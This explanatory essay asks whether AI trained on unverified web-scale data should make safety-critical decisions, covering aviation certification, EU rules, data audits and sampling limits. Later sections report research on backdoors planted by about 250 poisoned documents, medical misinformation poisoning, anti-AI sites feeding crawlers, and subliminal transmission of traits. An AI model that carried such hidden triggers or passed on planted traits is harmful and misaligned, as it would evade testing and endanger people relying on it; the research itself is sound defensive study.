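# Should AI trained on unverified data make safety-critical decisions?

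## The systems, the data and the argument against trusting them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage. The usual examples are aircraft flight controls and reactor shutdown systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote guidance on industrial AI with seven other agencies, and their examples include the equipment that runs a dam, treats wastewater or directs road traffic. For decades, engineers wrote the software in such systems by hand to meet written requirements. Some developers now want to include foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on very broad data, mostly from the internet, and then adapted to particular tasks. The best-known are the large language models behind chatbots. Nobody has read most of the material used to train them, and engineers, regulators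 and AI developers disagree about whether that rules them out of safety-critical decisions.

"Safety" here has its older, narrower engineering meaning, which an international standard gives as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". AI companies often use the word for other things, such as whether a model follows its developers' intentions or helps people misuse it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to this shift in meaning, partly because safety in the engineering sense always applies to a stated use in a stated setting. A language model that is not safety-critical when it drafts marketing emails becomes part of a safety-critical system when a nurse asks it what dose to give.

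### Three roles for the AI

Machine learning has already reached safety-critical settings. Makers of autonomous vehicles increasingly use general-purpose AI to extend what their vehicles can do, according to *The AI Safety Paradox*, a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, lists healthcare among the high-stakes settings AI is moving into. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, reports that the Lufthansa Group has investigated a troubleshooting assistant built on a large language model. Khlaaf and Myers West write that Israeli forces have used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets in Gaza.

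These uses differ in how much the machine does before a person has a say. It may inform a person by supplying a fact, a translation or a summary, which the person interprets before deciding. It may recommend an action, which happens only if a person accepts it. Or it may act without waiting for approval, though a person may be watching and able to step in.

NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the British nuclear regulator, divides AI action without approval into two levels. Limited control covers narrow actions such as setting the flow through a pipe. Full autonomy covers planning long sequences of actions across several connected systems, as a self-driving car does. The split matters because an engineer can list most of the ways a flow setting can go wrong (too high, too low) but has no such list for a machine that makes its own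 plans. EASA's levels differ slightly. Level 1 covers both supplying information and supporting a decision, level 2 covers automatic decisions under human oversight, and level 3 covers operation with little or no human intervention in real time.

An AI system that only informs people can still cause harm. A summary that omits the one critical reading can mislead an operator more than a wrong number would, because nothing on the screen looks odd. In the Israeli case, the AI nominally only informs, but a mistranslated phrase can help put someone on a target list before any machine has recommended anything.

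### How a foundation model is made

Deep learning, the method behind these models, uses examples instead of written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model as a layered network of simple units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers feed data through the network, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode whatever patterns in the data helped reduce the error.

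Most developers do not publish their data. The Allen Institute for AI published everything for its Olmo 3 models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full view of the process.

To collect training data, most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages gathered by crawlers, which are programs that follow links and save the pages they find. The Allen Institute's team added other sources, including a large set of academic PDFs.

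Software then filters the data. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small language model built mainly for German, reports that one release of Common Crawl held 2.3 billion documents. Keeping only those in the wanted language left 19.2 million. Rules about the quality of lines and whole documents cut that to 3.7 million, lists of banned addresses and profanities removed a few more, and deleting duplicates left 1.87 million. One person spending a minute on each remaining document would need about fifteen years of full-time work, or about 19,000 years for the whole release.

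None of those filters tests whether a statement is true. Newer pipelines supplement the rules with models that judge the text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), whose developers used one classifier to screen out prohibited content and fine-tuned other language models to score the quality of what remained. "Quality" here usually means that the text helps the finished model perform. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that all but the smallest models in its experiments eventually predicted text more accurately when trained on the raw, unfiltered pool than on the output of any of five filters. The pools held at most 10 billion tokens, which is tiny by commercial standards, so the result may not carry over to full scale, but the experiments do show that the field judges data by its effect on model performance.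 A web page that gives a wrong dose can pass every filter and improve the model's predictions.

Pretraining comes next. The network learns to predict the next token, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, errors and habits of reasoning together. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

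Fine-tuning comes last, when developers shape the raw predictor into something useful. They train it on worked examples and on pairs of better and worse answers, and they use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well on set tasks. A company that wants to use the model in a car or a control room may then adapt it again with its own data.

People do check some things, mostly at the start and end of development. They choose the sources, write the filtering rules, prepare some of the fine-tuning examples and test the result. Even in fine-tuning, much of the material can come from other models; the worked examples for Olmo 3 include synthetic ones. In between, where most of the learning happens, no one reads the data item by item. This is *web-scale data*, gathered automatically from the internet and too large for people to check piece by piece. *Verified data*, by contrast, is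 data that documented checks have shown to be traceable, unaltered, accurate and representative of the conditions of use. Coldicutt and colleagues add that data is often hardest to trace for tailored products built on someone else's model, and those are the products a hospital or a plant would buy.

### What conventional safety software has instead

The older way of building safety-critical software relies on documents as much as code. Engineers begin with the hazards, the ways the system could hurt someone. From each hazard they derive requirements, for instance that a burner's fuel valve must close within two seconds of the flame going out. Each requirement leads to a part of the design, then to particular lines of code, and then to tests. An assessor can trace any line back to the requirement it serves, or any hazard forward to the lines that deal with it. The method assumes that failures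 come from mistakes made in this process, and that careful people can find and remove those mistakes.

NCC Group points out that the AI part of a system lacks that trail. Someone can write down "identify people in the image", but not the right answer for every possible image. If they could, they could probably program it directly. The training data becomes, in effect, the specification. In conventional software, an engineer can change a faulty line and show that the rest of the program is unaffected, whereas retraining a model to fix one error alters its behaviour on every input and may well introduce new errors.

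All of this holds for any machine learning system, including a small network trained on a few thousand carefully labelled photographs. Web-scale data makes it worse in one respect, because nobody has read the data that serves as the system's specification.

### Relying on a system and having grounds to trust it

People can rely on a machine without good reason to. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), based on the US defence department's principles for AI, defines assurance as the *grounds* for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job within its defined scope without unacceptable risk. This definition doesn't depend on whether the people involved feel confident.

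Reliance on a system tends to grow from experience with it, which can mislead. An operator who has watched a system get a hundred easy cases right may carry that trust over to a hard one. Conditions may also change until they no longer resemble the training data (engineers call this distribution shift), while the operator's confidence stays the same. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Operators who get too many false alarms make the opposite mistake and learn to ignore alarms, including real ones. The dispute about unverified data is over how much trust a system deserves, and in both cases an outsider can't infer that from how much trust people place in it.

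### The critics' argument

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made separately. No critic sets it out in quite this form.

1. A trained system's behaviour depends on its data, so unchecked data can leave unknown hazards in it.
2. Nobody can verify web-scale data to the standard that safety requires.
3. Tests and operating experience cannot make up for this at the failure rates required.
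4. Technical safeguards and human approval cannot make up for it either.
5. So such systems should not make decisions on which human safety depends.

The argument needs every step to hold. Someone can accept that web-scale data is impossible to check and still reject the conclusion, if a long enough track record, a good enough safeguard or an attentive enough person can compensate. The argument therefore depends mostly on steps 3 and 4.

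Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, come closest to accepting the whole argument. They want foundation models in military use to meet the same risk thresholds as any other safety-critical system, and they think current models fall far short. One of their reasons is that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". That claim is too strong for today's models, which now solve problems whose answers were not in any training data. Step 1 requires only the weaker claim that a model may behave unpredictably where its data were sparse or wrong, which few engineers would dispute. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, Khlaaf said that the existing guardrails on generative AI fail in benign cases and are unlikely to hold in complex military operations.

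Other organisations support parts of the argument. NCC Group supports the step about testing: a model's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so passing tests on both is little evidence about the inputs in between, and there are far too many inputs to test them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concludes that current techniques do not reduce failure rates to the level many high-stakes settings require. The nine cybersecurity agencies come close to step 5 for industrial plants, where they say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. However, their stated reasons are that the models are unreliable and tend to make things up, and they would presumably say the same of a model trained on flawless data. The Dawn Project, a campaign group quoted by Computer Weekly, goes further and says that AI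 in potentially devastating uses must never fail in a safety-critical incident. No engineered system meets that standard, and the ordinary definition of safety allows for tolerable risk.

Engineers who disagree with the critics mostly do so at step 4. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby agree that near-complete understanding of an AI component is infeasible. They conclude that designers should trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that people can fully check. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) describes the aim as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues likewise want foundation models in vehicles and drones to serve as constrained assistants, with a verified controller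 ready to take over. How far this contradicts the critics depends on what counts as making the decision. If the model proposes a manoeuvre and a checked program can veto it, a critic might accept the arrangement on the grounds that the program makes the final decision.

Others challenge the argument more directly, saying that demonstrated performance is what matters, whatever the training data. They point out that hospitals judge surgeons by examinations, supervised practice and results, without auditing everything they have read. If a machine gets better results than a surgeon, they argue, rejecting it because of its training data will lead to avoidable deaths. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a version of this view that makes average human performance the threshold of acceptable risk. They reject it because AI failures differ unpredictably from human ones.

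That reply is only partly convincing. A machine that killed half as many people as human drivers do would still save lives, even if it failed in unfamiliar ways. But unfamiliar failures do increase the evidence needed to be sure that it kills so few. A driving test can be short because examiners know roughly what learners get wrong and can assume that anyone who passes can tell a pedestrian from a picture of one. They cannot assume that of a machine, and there is no agreed list of what to test instead.

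## What verifying training data means

The critics' argument depends on the claim that nobody can verify web-scale data to the standard that safety requires. Judging that claim requires knowing the standard, but "verified" can refer to at least five different checks, and a dataset can pass some of them and fail others.

### Five properties of a dataset

In one kind of landing aid, a neural network finds the runway in each camera image, and a display guides the pilot towards it. AIN's *EASA Addresses Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Updated Concept Paper* (2024) describes one from EASA's guidance, for use only on hard-surface runways, by day and in visual conditions (weather clear enough to fly by looking out of the window). Those limits make up its operational design domain, the declared conditions under which a system should work.

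Suppose the developers have 20,000 photographs taken on approach to forty airports, and staff have marked the four corners of the runway in each one. This dataset would have faults that are common in real ones.

Known origin means that someone can establish where each item came from and what people have done to it since. The developers can do this because every photograph comes from a logged flight, and the log gives the date, the aircraft, the camera and the name of the person who marked the corners.

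Integrity means that nobody has altered the data since collection, by accident or on purpose. When each file arrived, the developers computed a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that changes if even one pixel does. All 20,000 hashes still match, so the dataset passes this check too, although a match is no evidence that a file was correct when it arrived.

Some of the files are wrong. Many runways have a displaced threshold, a painted line some way in from the start of the tarmac, and aircraft must not touch down before it. At three of the forty airports, the staff marked the start of the tarmac instead. A network trained on those photographs may guide pilots to land short of the threshold. To catch the mistake, the developers need a second source for the correct corner positions. They could calculate where the corners should appear in the image from the surveyed position of the threshold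 and the aircraft's recorded position.

Completeness means that the data cover all the conditions in the operational design domain. The developers flew only between April and September, so they have no photographs of a January afternoon with the sun low over a wet runway, when glare can hide the markings. "By day and in visual conditions" includes such afternoons. Staff could inspect all 20,000 images without noticing the gap, because each one is a good picture of a runway. They would notice it only if they compared the images with a list of the required conditions.

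Representativeness means that the mix of data resembles the mix in real use. Here, 60 per cent of the photographs come from two large airports near the developers' office, where the runways are wide and the paint is fresh, while most customers fly into small airfields. The dataset may include every width of runway and still be unrepresentative. The system's average score on this dataset will overstate how well it works for its customers.

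Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If glare affects one approach in a hundred, a representative set of 20,000 photographs would contain 200 with glare, but the developers might want 2,000 to train the network properly. Adding the extra photographs would make the set unrepresentative. The developers can train on the enlarged set and estimate overall performance on a representative one, as long as they keep track of which is which.

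Completeness and representativeness also depend on the system's declared use. The same summer photographs could be a complete dataset for an air taxi that flies only in summer. Developers assemble the text for a general-purpose model without any one use in mind, so nobody can judge whether that text is complete or representative until someone specifies a use.

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, a catalogue entry for a 2026 standard on data management, similarly lists accuracy, completeness and representativeness under one heading and integrity and traceability under another.

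### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA has set out, in unusual detail for a safety regulator, how developers should verify training data. It started from the premise that the usual checks on aircraft software are uninformative for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives the example of coverage. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because any code they haven't reached may hide a fault. In a neural network, every input exercises every unit to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage yet provide almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

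EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which centres on demonstrating that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the trained component meets its requirements and handles inputs it has not seen before. As Aviation Today (2021) reported when the first guidance appeared, this shifts the burden of proof to showing that the data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model can generalise.

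The fullest published version is Issue 02 of EASA's AI concept paper, from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or act under human oversight. EASA presents it as early notice of its likely expectations rather than as binding rules, but can apply the objectives to individual products through special conditions. The steps below follow that guidance, using the runway camera as an example.

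To define the domain, the applicant first describes the conditions in which the whole aircraft system will operate, and then, in finer detail, the conditions the AI component has to handle. "Daytime" is enough in a pilot's manual, but for the network it has to be specified as a range of sun angles, along with ranges for distance, approach angle, runway width and anything else that changes the image. This description partly makes up for the inability to trace requirements to code, because an assessor who can't trace an output to a particular rule can still check that the input was within the declared conditions.

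**Deriving data requirements.** The applicant then turns the domain into measurable requirements. Some concern accuracy, such as how many pixels a marked corner may be off by. Others concern coverage, and the number of photographs they require grows quickly as conditions are added. If the developers choose five conditions that affect the image and divide each into four bands, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and they need 20,480 photographs to have twenty of each. With ten conditions there are about a million combinations, and they need more than 20 million photographs, which no applicant is likely to collect. In practice, the developers have to argue that some combinations cannot occur and that others make no difference to the network, and an assessor has to decide whether to believe them.

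**Collecting and labelling.** The developers gather the data, label it and check it against the requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the record EASA expects, which runs from the raw data through its preparation and each training run to the exact version of the model used in flight. If pilots report after approval that the system aims short at one airport, an investigator can use the record to find the badly marked corners in the photographs from that airport.

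Developers normally divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that they save for the end. The test set has to be independent of the other two, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a camera on an approaching aircraft takes many nearly identical frames. If developers shuffle all their images and set aside a tenth for testing, most of the test images will have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the network can score well by memorising. It would be safer to hold back whole airports, so that the network is tested on runways it has never seen.

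Engineers usually draw the development of safety software as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the matching tests. A report on neural networks in aviation, hosted by EASA, uses a W instead. The first dip runs from requirements through data management to training, and at the middle peak engineers verify the result of the learning process. On the second downstroke, they build the trained model into the aircraft's computer. The final upstroke includes testing the model there and an independent check of the data and the learning.

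The second dip exists because the model in the aircraft may differ slightly from the one the developers trained. They train it on powerful computers on the ground, and engineers may have to simplify it, for instance by rounding its numbers, to fit it on a small computer in the aircraft. They must document every conversion and show that it does not make the model worse. EASA also expects the model to stay fixed in service, because a network that kept learning would soon differ from the one that was tested.

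**Showing that the model generalises.** Finally, the applicant has to show that good results on the test data will carry over to real flights, and EASA asks for a limit on the difference that someone can put a number on. The simplest kind comes from a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality. If engineers test a finished model on *n* images, then for any margin ε,

P(|true failure rate − measured failure rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

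The engineers need about 18,400 images to be 95 per cent confident that the two rates are within one percentage point of each other. The formula holds only if each test image is an independent draw from the conditions that the aircraft will meet. If the test set has no glare in it, or consists of near-identical frames, the calculation will still produce a reassuring but wrong number. The work on the data therefore has to be done properly before the engineers can rely on the calculation.

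Other evidence includes theoretical limits based on the model's complexity, which are often too loose to be much use for large networks, and tests of whether small changes to an image disturb the output. MLEAP, a project in the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, looked for practical methods. EASA lists the project's three subjects as generalisation, completeness and representativeness, and robustness.

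### How far this evidence goes at present

Even an applicant who did all of this could not yet use machine learning for the aircraft functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Aviation engineers grade each component from A to E by what its failure could do, with A for catastrophic failures and B for hazardous ones. Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain nothing at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this restriction to limited experience in service and a lack of accepted assurance techniques, and they expect EASA to revisit it.

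The American regulator, the FAA, has instead started with particular products. One of the first was a function from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is at level D because the pilot decides whether to take the suggestion. Collins described the conditions of use, how it had collected and prepared the data and trained the network, and how the network had performed in tests, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so the engineers could presumably work out the right answer for any input. Few training sets are so easy to check. Photographs of runways are harder, and for most text no calculation would give the right answer.

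EASA has meanwhile begun to turn its guidance into rules. Its description of the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 02. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments for three months. It had not yet responded to them when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on its plans in September 2026. The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns without labels, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal is to fit this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

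The industry standard that would supply much of the detail is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) are writing it under the title *Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment Implemented with Machine Learning*, and in August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, gives the end of 2026 instead.

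### Models whose data the applicant cannot see

Learning assurance assumes that the applicant has the training data. A company that wants to put a commercial language model in a cockpit normally doesn't, because another company collected the text for other purposes and generally keeps it private. Without the data, the applicant can't document its origin, correct its errors or compare its coverage with the operational design domain.

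Issue 02 avoids the problem by leaving language models to later editions, and NPA 2025-07 leaves generative AI to a future extension. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for ten weeks of comment. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit facts and rules) and advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the draft, reports that language models are now in scope. It adds that off-the-shelf models may qualify "under strict criticality limits" and after careful evaluation of their performance. The post does not give the limits, and EASA's announcement does not mention off-the-shelf models, so neither settles how dangerous a function such a model could perform. One would expect EASA to be stricter with these models than with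 ones whose data it can examine, and it has so far kept even those away from levels A and B.

If the blog's account is right, EASA is prepared to accept tests in place of evidence about the data, provided that a failure could do only limited harm. This is closer to the critics' position than it may seem, because their conclusion concerns decisions on which human safety depends, and the failure of a level D component should cause no more than a minor problem. The critics and EASA would hardly disagree unless the limit allowed the model to be used in functions whose failure could injure passengers.

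An applicant can collect and verify a test set even for a model that somebody else trained, and all five properties apply to the test set as usual. But without access to the training data, the applicant can't be sure that the test set is independent. If the questions come from published manuals or accident reports, the model may well have been trained on them. The applicant could largely solve this by writing or recording new test material and keeping it off the internet, though this would add expense.

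An applicant may be able to avoid the question by using the model only as a tool, because EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

### Data duties in the AI Act and on the road

Article 10 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers the data used to train, validate and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. Developers must also consider where the data came from, how they labelled it, and the geographical and other features of the setting where people will use the system. The Act covers protection against tampering separately, in its article on cybersecurity.

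Together, these provisions cover all five properties, but more loosely than EASA does. The Act does not define "sufficiently" representative, and "to the best extent possible" allows for errors that a developer could not reasonably remove. EASA expects the applicant to set measurable requirements and show that the data meet them. The two sets of rules are meant to converge for aircraft, as EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to the section of the Act that contains Article 10.

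As first adopted, the Act applied Article 10 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delays of more than a year. The article also has a gap for foundation models. If a company develops a high-risk system without training a model, the article's duties cover only its test data. A supplier that builds a hospital product on an already trained language model, without doing any training itself, might argue that it qualifies for this lighter treatment.

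Carmakers have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the international standards body ISO published in 2024. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ELISA lists ISO/PAS 8800 alongside a draft, ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety more generally.

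Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that they must tell companies that build the model into products about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of its training data. These duties took effect in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers who release a model under an open licence can be exempt from some of the paperwork, but they must still publish the summary.

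The summary may give an aircraft maker or a hospital a rough idea of where the training data came from, but not the origin of each item. They could not use it to check whether a particular page was accurate, whether anyone had tampered with it, or whether the collection contained anything useful about landing in low winter sun.

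## Whether web-scale data can be verified

The company that trained a model has the data, so in principle it could make the checks that its customers cannot, but it would often have to start from poor records. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. More than 70 per cent had no stated licence on the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. When Hugging Face showed a licence, it was in the wrong category 66 per cent of the time and often allowed more than the dataset's author had intended. The team traced the datasets by hand and cut the share without a licence to 30 per cent.

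A licence governs who may use the data, whether or not the data are true, so a missing licence is not itself a safety fault. But the licence is one of the easiest facts to record, so if the people who released a dataset did not record it, they probably did not record who labelled each item either.

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, extended the audit to 3,916 datasets. They traced each one to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of repositories, websites and papers. For more than 55 per cent of the content, the dataset's licence conflicted with the terms of its sources.

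Two audits from 2026 followed the data into finished software. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets whose labels allow almost any use, provided the licence text stays with the data, and found that text missing from 96.5 per cent of them. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 routes from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3 per cent included at least one item with no declared licence. Only 7.1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face declare any training data, so the audit could not trace the rest.

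Some of the lost terms concern safety, such as bans on using a model for medical decision-making. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with restrictions of this type, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped them. A hospital that bought one of the 314 would not see the restrictions in its licence. The gaps should be easier to repair because they are concentrated. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for almost 90 per cent of the cases in which a model trained on unlicensed data had a definite licence.

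None of these auditors checked the quality of the data. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, did so for 26.5 million Slovak documents that had already passed the filters of FineWeb2, a public training corpus. They gave a language model search tools and asked it to look for systematic faults. Each search cost less than three dollars. The model found a content farm of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, which made up 5.3 per cent of the documents and 12.3 per cent of the words. A native speaker, who did not know where each page came from, judged 74 per cent of a small sample from the farm to be defective, against 8 per cent of a random sample.

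### What a random sample can rule out

The Slovak farm was easy to find because it was so large. A random sample of 55 documents would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of its pages. Sampling has also been used on much larger collections. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) used a downloaded sample of 12.8 million items to estimate how much personal information was in *CommonPool*, which contains 12.8 billion items from the web. Even that sample was hard to examine in full. Sampling could also estimate how much of a corpus concerns a particular situation, such as landing in low winter sun. Once someone had declared the intended use, that estimate could support a claim about the data's completeness.

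It works much less well for rare faults. Take a hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, and suppose that checkers read 3,000 at random and find nothing wrong. If a proportion *p* of the corpus is bad, the chance that they would miss all of it is

(1 − p)^3000

This probability falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. The checkers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the corpus is bad, but that could still be 10 million documents.

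Now suppose that someone has planted 250 documents in the corpus. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing even one of them, the checkers need a sample of size *n*, where

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000,000)^n = 0.95

Checkers would have to read about 120 million documents to have a good chance of finding at least one of 250 bad ones. At a minute each, that is roughly a thousand years of full-time work for one person, and the other 249 may remain in the corpus. For a 95 per cent chance of finding all 250, the checkers would have to read 99.98 per cent of the corpus. Both figures assume that a reader always recognises a bad document.

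Software could read the documents. Šuppa and colleagues put the price of classifying documents with a language model at $3.42 per thousand, or about a seventh of that for the tokens alone. Classifying 10 billion documents would cost between $5 million and $34 million, which a large developer could afford, but these prices cover only the first 400 characters of each document.

Accuracy is the harder problem. If the model wrongly flags one good document in a thousand, it will raise 10 million false alarms, and someone will have to find the 250 real cases among them. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to mark the faults in deliberately corrupted text and code. The models' agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92. A stronger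 model would presumably do better, at least on broken code, which it can run. To check a false claim about a drug, it would need another source.

### How little bad data it takes

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The study is about data poisoning, which means deliberately placing items in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

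The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data for each. They designed the documents to make a model produce gibberish only when a prompt contained a certain phrase. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and an ordinary test would miss it unless the test happened to include the phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models' training data, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens.

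The team also poisoned the data used to fine-tune existing models, to make them comply with harmful requests when the phrase was present. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. For one model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The team chose gibberish, a low-stakes behaviour, partly because it is easy to measure before fine-tuning. The study does not show whether 250 documents could teach a much larger model to misread a particular instrument, and Anthropic notes in its summary that earlier researchers found more complex behaviours harder to plant. The team also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that comes before release. In a related experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic adds that an attacker's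 main difficulty is getting chosen pages into the training data.

Some pages of this sort do get into the public archives. Opponents of AI have set up sites that feed generated text to crawlers, to waste the crawlers' time or to corrupt the models. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. Only 14 came from a service designed to corrupt models, and the researchers did not train a model to test the documents' effect.

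In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training corpus. They planted false medical information on some medical topics and left others unchanged as controls. According to PSNet (2025), a US government site on patient safety, even a small amount of misinformation produced models that could put patients at risk. No patient received the models' advice during the simulation.

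The study's supplement includes Alber and colleagues' count of medical terms in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A model might be most exposed to false statements about uncommon medicines, because the data presumably contains fewer true statements to counter them. False statements need not come from an attacker. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that relying on unverified data also leaves models open to information that is merely poor or inaccurate.

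The team's remedy was an algorithm that compares each medical statement in the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. People can check a database like that, which they cannot do for The Pile. But the method does not verify the training data, and it can only screen statements that the database covers.

### Data that looks harmless

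A doctor could have spotted the errors in the false medical text, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) studied data in which a reader would find nothing wrong. The researchers had a language model with a particular trait, such as a preference for owls, generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it began to prefer owls too. The version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that this happened even after the researchers had removed references to the trait. They also tested broadly harmful behaviour as a trait.

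The effect requires both models to start from the same pretrained base model. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the traits they tested were simple and that the mechanism is unclear.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they adjusted all the weights instead. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the instructions used in its fine-tuning, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers removed them. Their explanation may not cover every case, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's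 own service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works.

It is hard to say how much this matters for web-scale data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. But that text comes from many models, whereas the experiments used data from a single model with the same base as the one being trained. The risk is probably greater when a developer deliberately trains a new model on the output of an older, related model. Checking every item for accuracy would not help in that case.

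It might be possible to check the trained model instead of its data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a model's hidden traits from how fine-tuning changed its weights, without access to the data. The method applies to LoRA fine-tuning, so it can't yet be used to examine a whole pretrained model.

### Filters and curated collections

Developers already filter web text, and they could add filters for accuracy. The publicly available filters respond mainly to a document's form. Zhang and colleagues collected text and code from the service that aims to corrupt models and ran it through four public filtering pipelines. Human annotators had found faults in two-thirds of the code, but the pipeline for code passed 93.6 per cent of it, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. Filtering barely changed the proportion of code with faults.

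For text, the pass rate ranged from 0.1 to 50.8 per cent, depending on the pipeline. The two stricter pipelines also rejected nearly all genuine technical documentation. No pipeline removed a document because of its errors. Commercial developers may have better filters, but outsiders cannot test them.

Filters are good at removing faults that someone has already identified. Šuppa and colleagues wrote a rule for each suspected fault. The rules scan all 26.5 million Slovak documents in 0.7 seconds because they use information recorded during earlier processing, and a developer can rerun them on every new crawl. One of the seven rules flagged mostly good documents, which the team learned only because a native speaker read a sample.

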